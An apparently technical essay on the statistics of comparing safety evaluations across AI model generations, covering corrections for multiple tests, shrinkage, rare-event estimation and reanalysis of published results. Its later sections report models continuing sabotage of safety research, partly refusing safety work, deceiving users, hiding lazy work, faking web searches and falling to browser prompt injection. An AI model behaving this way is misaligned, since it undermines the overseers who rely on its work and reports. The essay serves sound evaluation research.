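The Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds come from comparing the number of findings with the number chance alone would produce. With ten tests and a cutoff of 0.024, chance would produce about 0.24 findings. The developer has five, so an estimated 4.8% of them are false. Raising the cutoff to 0.04 gives six findings, but chance would produce about 0.4, which raises the estimated false share to 6.7%. That share is too high.

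A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over the whole list, so the chance of being false varies between findings and is highest for the weakest ones. When metrics are positively correlated, the average still holds over many audits, but a single audit can contain a large cluster of false findings. A stricter version, which Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2001, allows for any kind of correlation. In the example, it keeps only the difference with a p-value of 0.001.

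The choice of method can matter even with a few strong results. Gelman and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that gave extra support to premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites. The effect on test scores was significant at seven sites without correction, at five with a Bonferroni correction, and at six when they limited the false discovery rate.

A developer with the full audit data can also measure the correlation between metrics instead of assuming the worst case, as Bonferroni does. For each scenario, software randomly decides whether to swap the two models' results, keeping all 57 scores for a transcript together. It then recalculates every difference in units of its standard error and records the largest. After repeating this thousands of times, it sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the recorded differences exceed. If the metrics formed ten groups, with the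 metrics in each group moving together, this method would set the p-value threshold at about 0.005, compared with 0.0009 for Bonferroni with 57 tests.

### Rankings and small categories

Ranking four categories of harm takes six pairwise comparisons, and ranking 20 models takes 190.

Hu and colleagues call a response an escalation when it is more severe than its prompt. In 1,250 human-labeled responses, they counted 17 escalations for sexual content, 16 for violence, 13 for hate and 6 for self-harm, and concluded that the intervals overlap too much to rank the categories. Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, but testing the differences directly supports the same conclusion. The largest difference, 17 against 6, has a p-value of about 0.035 if no response escalated in two categories at once. This isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction for six pairwise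 comparisons, which requires 0.0083, and no difference is significant under Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg either.

Hu and colleagues could draw a firmer conclusion about persistence, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response in the same category. Persistence was 24.9% for sexual content and between 7.3% and 11.3% for the other three categories. They had specified in advance that they would compare sexual content with each of the others, and they raised the confidence level of each interval from 95% to 98.33% to account for making three comparisons. The smallest difference, between sexual content and self-harm, was 13.6 percentage points, with an interval from 2.8 to 23.9.

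Holm's method can leave a ranking incomplete, as it did in a separate test where an AI judge scored six models' responses to 600 public prompts. Grok 4 gave significantly more harmful responses than each of the other five models. Its escalation rate of 9.7% was also significantly higher than those of four models, but not significantly higher than DeepSeek-V3.1's 7.8% (p = 0.099 after correction).

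Smaller test sets have too few prompts to support all the comparisons they make possible. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 20 models in ten safety domains with 25 prompts in each. Comparing every pair of models in every domain would take 1,900 tests. If all the models were equally safe and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, 95 of those tests would be falsely significant on average. With a Bonferroni correction, a model that failed none of the 25 prompts in a domain would differ significantly only from one that failed at least 14. Contreras used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the models differ at all but can't establish which models differ in which domain. It found differences among the models, whose average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%.

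### Pulling noisy estimates toward a common average

The corrections above leave each estimate where it is and demand stronger evidence before calling it a difference. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, changes the estimates themselves. It treats the true changes in different behaviors as draws from one distribution, and uses the data on all the behaviors to estimate that distribution's average and spread. If the spread (the standard deviation of the true changes) is τ and the standard error of one observed change is s, the model moves the estimate to

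adjusted change = average change + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (observed change − average change)

An estimate based on plenty of data has a small s and hardly moves, while one based on few incidents has a large s and moves most of the way to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. Gelman and colleagues argue that it makes false findings less likely and loses less power to detect true differences than traditional corrections do.

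The UK AI Security Institute has developed software that applies this approach to AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model with several levels. Each language model has an overall score on the log-odds scale, its scores for domains such as coding vary around that, and its scores for individual benchmarks vary around the domain scores. The paper and UK AISI's web summary of it, also titled *HiBayES*, both say that no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary because one model estimates everything together.

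Their comparison of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a weak test of this claim. It covered four capability benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each, so the estimates needed little shrinkage. The hierarchical model gave differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, in which GPT-4o did better on two benchmarks.

Misbehavior data would need different priors from those in this example. The prior for the overall log odds is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its probability on rates between about 12% and 88%. If this prior were used to estimate a single misbehavior rate from 1 incident in 1,000 runs, the most likely log odds would correspond to a rate of about 0.6%, six times the observed rate. The priors for the spread between domains and benchmarks are also narrow, so with few incidents they would force nearly complete pooling.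 Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before an analysis, which would reveal the problem.

Developers should also avoid the rule of declaring two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose the older model misbehaved in 20 of 10,000 runs and the newer one in none of 100. Their intervals are about 0.1% to 0.3% and 0% to 3%, so the models would count as equivalent under the rule, even though the newer one's rate could be more than ten times as high.

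Other results support hierarchical models when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways to calculate uncertainty and reports that ignoring the structure of the data can produce spurious differences between models. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as stable as those from resampling whole clusters. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because an estimate that depends heavily on the common average will be stable even if it is inaccurate.

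In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use a hierarchical model that groups similar prompts by numerical representations of their text. They report errors 4% to 73% smaller on tests of resistance to attacks. But Bayesian methods are still not standard. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that uses only frequentist methods. The paper describes Bayesian methods as appealing for small samples but leaves them to future work.

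### How shrinkage can hide a regression

Shrinkage works best when all the behaviors changed for similar reasons. Suppose most behaviors improved from one generation to the next, with the odds of misbehavior falling by about a quarter on average. Suppose also that the changes, which average −0.3 on the log-odds scale, have a spread τ of 0.3, and that one behavior got worse, rising from 4 incidents to 12 in the same number of runs.

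The observed change for that behavior is ln(12/4), or 1.10, with a standard error of √(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.58. The formula keeps 21% of the change's distance from the average, so the adjusted change is almost exactly zero. Shrinkage therefore lowers the probability that the behavior became more common to 50%, from about 97% when the behavior is analyzed on its own with a flat prior.

If this behavior is like the others, the adjusted figure is the better estimate, because a tripling based on 16 incidents is more likely to be due to chance when everything else improved. But the developer may have changed the training in a way that affected only this behavior, for example by rewarding the model for finishing long tasks without asking for approval. In that case the other behaviors are a poor guide, and the adjustment hides a real regression. With ten times as many runs and the same ratio of incidents,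 the adjusted estimate would be a doubling, so more data would eventually reveal the regression.

A developer can reduce this danger by pooling only behaviors that are likely to change together, such as different kinds of weapons assistance. Gelman and colleagues also note that a statistical model with further information about each group can pull estimates toward a value predicted from that information instead of a common average. Replacing the normal distribution with one that allows occasional extreme values makes the model less likely to smooth away an isolated jump. Whatever statistical model the developer uses, it should publish the original counts beside the adjusted estimates.

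### The dispute over correction in safety work

Developers have a commercial interest in announcing improvements, which is a good reason to correct for multiple tests. Without correction, a developer with 57 metrics could expect 1.4 false improvements against one predecessor and 4.3 against three, even if nothing had changed between generations, so nearly every release would show some apparent progress.

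But the same correction makes real regressions harder to find. If an ordinary 5% test would detect a regression 80% of the time, a Bonferroni-corrected test would detect it 30% of the time with 57 comparisons and 21% with 171. With 171 comparisons, a behavior that never appeared in the older model could appear 12 times in the same number of runs of the newer one without the difference being significant. Adding metrics for humor and creativity would also make it harder to detect an increase in help with chemical weapons. Drug trials have a similar problem, because they record many kinds of side effects in too few patients to compare treatments reliably on most of them.

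Gelman and colleagues doubt the assumption behind the corrections, that two true values can be exactly equal. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. Their doubt fits comparisons between model generations well, since changes in training probably alter most misbehavior rates at least slightly. The objection is weaker for public claims of improvement, because a reader who chooses a model for its lower fraud score gains little if the difference is real but negligible.

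A developer can meet both concerns by using different rules for improvements and regressions. It corrects claims of improvement for multiple comparisons, but applies the two-stage test described earlier to possible regressions, flagging them with a loose threshold and retesting them on fresh runs. The table compares rules for 57 independent metrics and one predecessor. The last column is for a regression that an ordinary 5% test would detect 80% of the time.

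| Rule for regressions | False regressions expected if nothing changed | Chance of detecting the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, two-sided 5% overall | 0.03 | 30% |
| No correction, two-sided 5% | 1.4 | 80% |
| No correction, one-sided 10% | 5.7 | 94% |
| One-sided 10%, then confirmed at 10% on equally many fresh runs | 0.6 | 88% |

The two-stage rule does better than an ordinary 5% test on both counts. The second stage also takes fewer runs than repeating the whole audit, because the developer can rerun only the scenarios relevant to the flagged behaviors. The rerun must include all of those scenarios, not just the ones where the newer model failed. Fresh runs protect only against chance, so a judge that misreads the newer model's style will make the same mistake again.

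A system card with stricter rules for reporting improvements than regressions can make a model look worse than it is. Labeling unconfirmed regressions as such and publishing the rerun results largely addresses this problem. For the most serious behaviors, a safety team should read every flagged transcript regardless of the p-value.

### Naming the main metrics in advance

A developer who names a few primary metrics before testing needs a much milder correction. With five primary metrics, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.01, and the regression in the table would be detected 59% of the time instead of 30%. *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, similarly says that multiple tests are not a concern in some trials that define their primary variables in advance and treat all the others as supportive. Otherwise, researchers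 usually have to divide the permitted false positive rate among the tests.

Sadi and colleagues followed this practice in their study of factual errors. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any responses, corrected six confirmatory tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, and labeled everything else exploratory. For one hypothesis, they set a minimum effect size of a 15-percentage-point increase in the error rate, and they observed an increase of 38.2 points.

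The researchers departed from their registered plan, but registration made the changes visible. The paper lists nine deviations, including 247 relabeled answers. The researchers had also planned to score how complete the answers were, but measured their length instead. A second version of the registration, added after scoring, reworded some hypotheses, so the researchers tested the original wording. If a developer published a similar plan before an audit, readers could check whether the headline metrics were the ones the developer had intended to emphasize.

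Primary metrics work best for behaviors a developer already worries about. A new kind of misbehavior often appears first in an exploratory metric or an unexpected transcript, so the developer should still screen all the other metrics for regressions.

### Selective emphasis and late additions

A summary can mislead by featuring the most favorable metrics, even if the card reports all of them. If two models behave identically on 57 independent metrics, the largest apparent improvement will average about 2.3 standard errors. Considered alone, a difference of that size has a p-value of about 0.02, so a headline based on it would look convincing even though nothing had changed. Readers can correct for this selection only if the card lists every metric.

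Adding or removing metrics after seeing the results creates a similar bias. Anthropic introduced three new dimensions in the Opus 5 audit: bypassing a required approval, proposing a security shortcut for convenience, and condescension toward the user. Internal users had complained of a condescending tone, especially in earlier snapshots (versions saved during training), and the audit then found slightly more condescension in Opus 5 than in the other models. If the complaints prompted the new metric, it helped find a problem but biased the comparison against the newer model, because nobody had searched equally hard for the older models' faults. Choosing a metric because the newer model does well on it would bias the comparison in that model's favor. Readers can check for these biases only if the developer records when and why it added each metric.

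Extra metrics can also help weak claims pass the Benjamini-Hochberg method. In the earlier example, the difference with a p-value of 0.04 failed because its threshold was 0.030. If the developer adds 20 behaviors with obvious improvements and p-values near zero, the threshold rises to 0.043 and the difference passes. If the developer instead chooses the groups of metrics in advance and corrects each group separately, obvious improvements in one area can't raise the threshold for doubtful claims in another.

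### Testing many snapshots

Developers also test the same model repeatedly as they train it. Anthropic tested Opus 5 throughout the later stages of training, and reports results for the final model unless it specifies otherwise. Repeated testing can catch problems early, but the reported scores are biased if the developer also used them to choose a snapshot. Suppose five snapshots are all exactly as safe as the older model, and the developer compares each with the same set of results for that model. The chance that at least one snapshot looks significantly safer is about 9%, compared with 2.5% for a single snapshot.

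Testing the chosen snapshot again on fresh runs removes this bias, but it doesn't remove the effect of adjusting the training until the model does well on a particular list of scenarios. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its evaluations don't use the same prompts, tools or detailed scenario designs as its training, which keeps the model from learning the test directly. Developers can still favor training that happens to suit the test, so the final comparison should include scenarios that weren't used to choose the snapshot.

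Checking a test repeatedly as runs accumulate also raises the false-alarm rate. A developer who checks at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5% will find a false difference about 14% of the time. Dividing the permitted error among the planned checks keeps the total at 5%. The betting test described earlier, which raises an alarm when an imaginary dollar grows to $20, allows a check after every batch.

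## Estimating rates too small to count

These corrections don't help when there are no incidents to count. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, an audit of 3,200 investigations has about a 0.3% chance of containing even one incident. Yet a service that answers a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 incidents in that time. Showing that a new model has halved that rate would take about 47 million runs per model.

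Researchers have found ways to estimate very low rates from far fewer runs than counting would take. They designed most of these methods to measure one model at a time, so a developer who wants to compare two generations of a model also has to check that the method works equally well on both.

### Replaying real conversations

The simplest approach is to count misbehavior on a much larger scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI judge checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of flagged replies is the forecast for real use. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast by applying the same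 judge to real conversations.

Replayed conversations have a more realistic mix of situations than written scenarios, and models rarely classify them as tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests.

Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts for three successive releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused failures before, did so in 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right, which gives a p-value of 0.06 on McNemar's test. Three of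 those five cases involved extremism, for which the usual test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change.

Some of the correct predictions were also largely luck. The simulated rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. With about 200,000 replayed conversations, that is roughly one incident compared with two.

For GPT-5.4, forecasts of the rates themselves were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, although they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest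 errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools respond. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Outside evaluators can use public conversations instead. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the simulation correctly identified in 64% of comparisons which of two models would have the lower rate. That accuracy is better than guessing, but it makes any single comparison weak evidence.

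Replaying, like any method based on counting, finds too few incidents to estimate a rate when the behavior is rare enough. OpenAI says that it can't measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior takes even more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. Even with that assumption, about 700,000 conversations were enough to rule out only new behaviors more common than about one in 35,000.

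### Importance sampling

For rarer behavior, a developer can make a model misbehave often and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling draws replies from a second model, called the proposal, and gives each reply a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the tested model / its probability under the proposal

The estimated rate is the total weight of the misbehaving replies divided by the number of all replies drawn.

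Suppose the tested model misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 replies to some request, and the proposal does so in half of its replies. If every misbehaving reply is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal, each has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 replies sampled from the proposal will contain misbehavior, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 5 million replies to be as precise.

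In practice, the weights vary enormously because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences in token probabilities multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the tested model than under the proposal, the reply has a weight of about 17,000.

The method works worst when the proposal hardly ever produces some kinds of misbehavior. Suppose that half of the tested model's misbehavior takes a form that appears in only 1 of 10,000 of the proposal's replies, and that each such reply has a weight of 0.5. A sample of 500 replies will miss this form 95% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. In the other 5% of samples, the estimate will be at least ten times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over many samples, but nearly every individual estimate is too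 low. A developer whose sample misses this form cannot tell from the sample, because the weights are all similar and the confidence interval is narrow.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made their proposals by altering the tested model. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly removed it so that the model refused less often. They limited the weights in two ways. They mixed in some of the original model's token probabilities, so that the proposal could produce any reply the original model could. They also switched back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens had the same probability under both models and didn't affect the weight.

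They tested this on five small open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. As a benchmark, they counted harmful replies among 10,000 direct samples per request. Importance sampling generally matched the benchmark with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a useful reduction but far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the ideal example above.

The benchmark is too small to confirm the lowest estimates. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 produces an average of one harmful reply in 10,000 samples, and the 95% interval for that count runs from a rate of 0.00025% to 0.056%. The estimate for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting.

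The experiment also showed that which of two models is safer can depend on how many times a request is repeated. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer of the requests than Qwen 2.5 7B up to about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000 samples, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once and Qwen 64%. A developer comparing two model generations should therefore decide in advance whether the claim concerns ordinary users or someone who repeats a request thousands of times.

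Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite. Importance sampling removes much of the noise from sampling replies, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about wordings. It requires access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it in this form on most commercial models.

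### Reaching a rare event in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate small probabilities using only a model's replies. Their method, RareTrap, treats a rare event as the last in a series of less rare ones:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and score how extreme each reply is.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most extreme replies, and use the lowest of their scores as a threshold.
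3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the reply below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until the threshold would reach the target score, then multiply the shares that passed each stage.

For example, they estimated how often Qwen3-14B writes at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt. The longest tenth of the first replies had at least 330 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set had at least 562. In the third set, 39% reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.39%, using 2,800 prompts. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated that about 1 in 4,300 prompts leads to a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. They used 3,700 prompts. Sampling directly with that many would produce about one such reply.

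The study measured only excessive length and repetition, which increase gradually, but sabotage may not. If a judge gives nearly every transcript the minimum score, the method has no top tenth to continue from. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct counting in four settings and found close agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

Eshra and colleagues generate prompts by choosing random points in the space that a small surrogate model uses to represent tokens, and taking the nearest tokens. If the surrogate stays the same, all models are tested on prompts from the same distribution, as a fair comparison requires. But the gap between two models can depend on the surrogate. With one surrogate, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates of extreme repetition, at 5.7% and 5.0%. With another, the rates were 0.61%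 and 0.09%, about a sevenfold difference. The researchers therefore present their figures as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

Safety filters can distort such comparisons too. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, about 39 times as often as Sonnet 4.6, but a filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet. If the blocked prompts would have reached that length as often as the rest, the filter accounts for a factor of nearly four in the gap. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings.

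### Extrapolating from the most provocative queries

A large service receives queries far more provocative than any in a test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how models will respond to them. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behavior. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten queries with the highest scores. To these they fit a straight line:

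ln(share of queries with at least this score) = a × score + b

Extending the line gives the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the probability's base-ten exponent by the same proportion. Suppose the fitted line gives 10⁻⁶ for the top 1 in 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the exponents for the top 1 in 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 are about −2.7, −1.8 and −1.2. The other columns show the results if the value at 1 in 1,000 is about three times lower or higher.

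| Top share of queries | Lower value | Central value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 6.5% | 20% |

The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution, which contains the most provocative queries. In extreme-value theory, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel, for which the line is straight far enough into the tail. They justify the choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training and partly by its fit to their data. But ten queries out of a few hundred may not be far enough into the tail. The line also can't account for a kind of query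 that was missing from the test, such as one containing a cue that affects only one model.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

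Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a chosen elicitation probability were better, off by an average factor of 6 to 7. Forecasts of the probability that at least one reply in a whole deployment would contain the harmful sentence were off by an average factor of about 20. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did much worse on each measure. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a relevant keyword, forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

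These errors come from tests in which the later queries had the same source as the earlier ones. Real users change what they ask, especially when a new model can do more, and Jones and colleagues did not test that. They also give no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts.

### Comparing two estimated rates

A forecast error that is tolerable for one model can be too large for comparing two. If each forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 6 and the errors are independent, the ratio of the two forecasts is typically wrong by a factor of about 13, so a developer could not tell whether one model's rate was half or double the other's.

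In a test resembling such a comparison, Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models would write the more provocative queries for a given budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Even a hundredfold difference between model generations might therefore appear in the wrong direction about one time in five.

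Giving both models the same queries doesn't remove errors that affect only one of them, and a standard significance test can't detect such errors. OpenAI's simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall from 56.2 to 37.8 incidents per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With about 200,000 conversations for each model, that fall has a p-value of about 0.01. In real use, the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7, so replaying more conversations would only have made the wrong prediction look more certain.

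Importance sampling can fail in the same way if a developer tunes the proposal on the older model and reuses it for the newer one. Suppose both models misbehave equally often, but half of the newer model's misbehavior takes a form that the proposal rarely produces. As in the earlier example, the newer model's estimate will usually be half its true rate, and the developer will report a false improvement. Angell and colleagues choose a separate proposal for each model, which reduces this risk. As a further safeguard, the developer can sample from an equal mixture of an old and a new proposal for both models, provided the software can calculate each reply's probability under both models and both proposals.

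The developer can also test the method on behaviors common enough to count in both models. If the method correctly estimates the ratio between the two models for a behavior that occurs 1 in 1,000 times, its estimate for one that occurs 1 in a million times is more trustworthy, though the rarer behavior may still arise in a different way. For deployment simulation, the best check is to replay a model's own conversations and compare the result with that model's real rate. Before release, a developer can do this only for the older model.

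## Which published differences between model generations hold up

Developers rarely publish everything needed for a significance test, so checking their claims requires assumptions. Unless a source states otherwise, the calculations below assume that both models had the same number of runs, that the judge made the same errors on both, and that nobody picked the scenarios because one of the models had failed in them. The p-values are two-sided and come from Fisher's test or the coin-toss approximation to it. The tests are unpaired because the sources don't report which scenarios each model failed.

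Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A difference survives correction if it stays significant when Holm's method is applied to the related comparisons in the same source and the design effect is assumed to be 2, which makes two runs worth one independent run. A difference survives only as a single test if it fails this standard but has a p-value below 0.05 when the runs are treated as independent. A difference with a higher p-value is indistinguishable from noise, but that doesn't show that the models are equal. The remaining claims can't be judged from what the developer published.

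### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage test

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. For the Opus 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute ran two versions of this test on Opus 5 and four older Anthropic models. In the first version, nothing pushed the model toward sabotage, and Opus 5 never compromised the research.

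In the second, which began with the sabotage apparently already under way, Opus 5 actively continued it in 2 of 1,482 runs. For the older models, Anthropic reports only the institute's percentages. If each of them also had 1,482 runs, the counts would be as follows.

| Model | Reported rate | Incidents in 1,482 runs | p-value against Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.1% | 2 | |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 12 | 0.013 |
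| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 12 | 0.013 |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 25 | below 0.00001 |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | about 202 | far below 0.00001 |

Of the 14 incidents, two came from Opus 5 and 12 from Opus 4.8. By the coin-toss method, if the two models had the same underlying rate, the probability that Opus 5 would account for two or fewer is 106/16,384, or 0.65%. Doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 1.3%. The 95% interval for the ratio is wide, with Opus 5's rate anywhere from 2% to 75% of Opus 4.8's. The fall is between about 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points.

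Opus 5 is compared with four older models, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.0127, which narrowly misses that threshold. The result is significant under Holm's method, because the two Mythos comparisons are strong enough to raise the thresholds for the remaining two to 0.025 and 0.05. The mid-p method gives 0.007, which is significant under either correction. The result is borderline because it depends on which of these standard methods is used.

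The number of separate scenarios matters more than the choice of correction. The institute acknowledges "limited scenario coverage" but doesn't report how many scenarios produced the 1,482 runs. A design effect of 2 would raise the p-value to about 0.06, and a design effect of 3 would raise it to about 0.12. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is therefore statistically significant only if it is treated as a single test and the design effect is below about 2.

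Pooling the two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, lowers the p-value to 0.005 (2 incidents in 1,482 runs against 24 in 2,964), or to about 0.05 with a design effect of 2. This is weaker evidence than such p-values would normally be, because the reason to pool the two models is that their rates turned out to be the same.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is 12 to 15 percentage points and would remain statistically significant even with a design effect of 50. In the same table, Mythos 5 continued the sabotage about eight times as often as Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line (interval 5 to 13 times). A developer who looked only at the newest model's record would miss this increase one generation earlier.

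The institute tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 but reran the tests on the released versions of the other four models. Its result for Opus 5 applies to the released model only if later training didn't change this behavior.

The institute also measured how often each model partly refused to help with safety research. Opus 5 did so in 11.1% of cases, compared with 9.4% for Opus 4.8, 18.1% for Opus 4.7, 7.7% for Mythos Preview and 7.2% for Mythos 5. The institute calls these rates similar, but readers can't judge that without the number of runs. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 would be statistically significant only with about 2,400 independent runs per model, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would need only about 420. So Opus 5 may really partly refuse more often than Mythos 5.

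A model's reasoning and its output disagreed at a rate of 1.6% for Opus 5, 2.7% for Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Opus 4.8, 5.0% for Mythos Preview and 15.6% for Mythos 5. If each percentage is also based on 1,482 runs, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 remains statistically significant after correction, but its improvement over Opus 4.7 (roughly 24 incidents against 40) has a p-value of about 0.06.

### What the error bars in Anthropic's audit allow

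In the automated audit of Opus 5, Anthropic describes many differences with words like "significantly", "slightly" and "within noise", but gives no p-values or counts. It reports that reckless tool use is "significantly down" and that Opus 5 also shows significantly less self-serving bias, less drift in character over long conversations and less unfaithful thinking, where the model's private reasoning would surprise someone who had read only its replies. It also reports large reductions in deceiving users and in failing to disclose bad or lazy work.

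Anthropic mostly describes the unfavorable differences in softer terms. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on harmful sexual content and within noise of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic writes that it "saw no significant regressions" in that group of metrics. Misrepresenting the contents of files or messages rose slightly, within the range of expected noise. Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more than Mythos 5 did. These descriptions may all be accurate, but Anthropic doesn't report an interval for any of the changes that would show how large a regression the data allow.

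Readers can work out some of this from the charts, which show a 95% error bar for each average. If two bars each extend a distance h above and below their averages, the averages must be about 1.4h apart to pass a single test, as explained earlier, and about 2.6h apart to pass with a Bonferroni correction for all 171 comparisons. When the bars barely clear each other, the averages are 2h apart, so a difference can fail the corrected test even when the bars don't overlap.

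The same error bars also show how much worse the newer model could plausibly be. If its average is 1.30 and the older model's is 1.26, each with an error bar of ±0.05, the increase is 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.11. A reader who would accept an increase of 0.15 can treat the newer model as no worse on that metric, but a reader who would accept only 0.05 can't.

These rules are probably too cautious in one way, because both models ran the same scenarios and a paired comparison would reduce the uncertainty of the difference. But they may also be too lenient, because Anthropic sampled each scenario twice and it's unclear from the captions whether the error bars account for this. If two investigations of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5 and the bars ignore it, the bars should be about 22% longer.

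The bars still can't show whether severe misbehavior became rarer, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of transcripts at each score. The audit therefore supports claims about average scores, but readers can't use it to judge claims about misbehavior rates. The Opus 4.8 audit has the same limitation because it also reported averages.

### Browser attacks, and a hidden-task test

Anthropic's prompt-injection results are easier to check because the card gives counts. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments, again with extended thinking and no added safeguards. Attackers succeeded at least once in 81 environments against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. The difference is 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval 44 to 63), which holds up under any reasonable correction.

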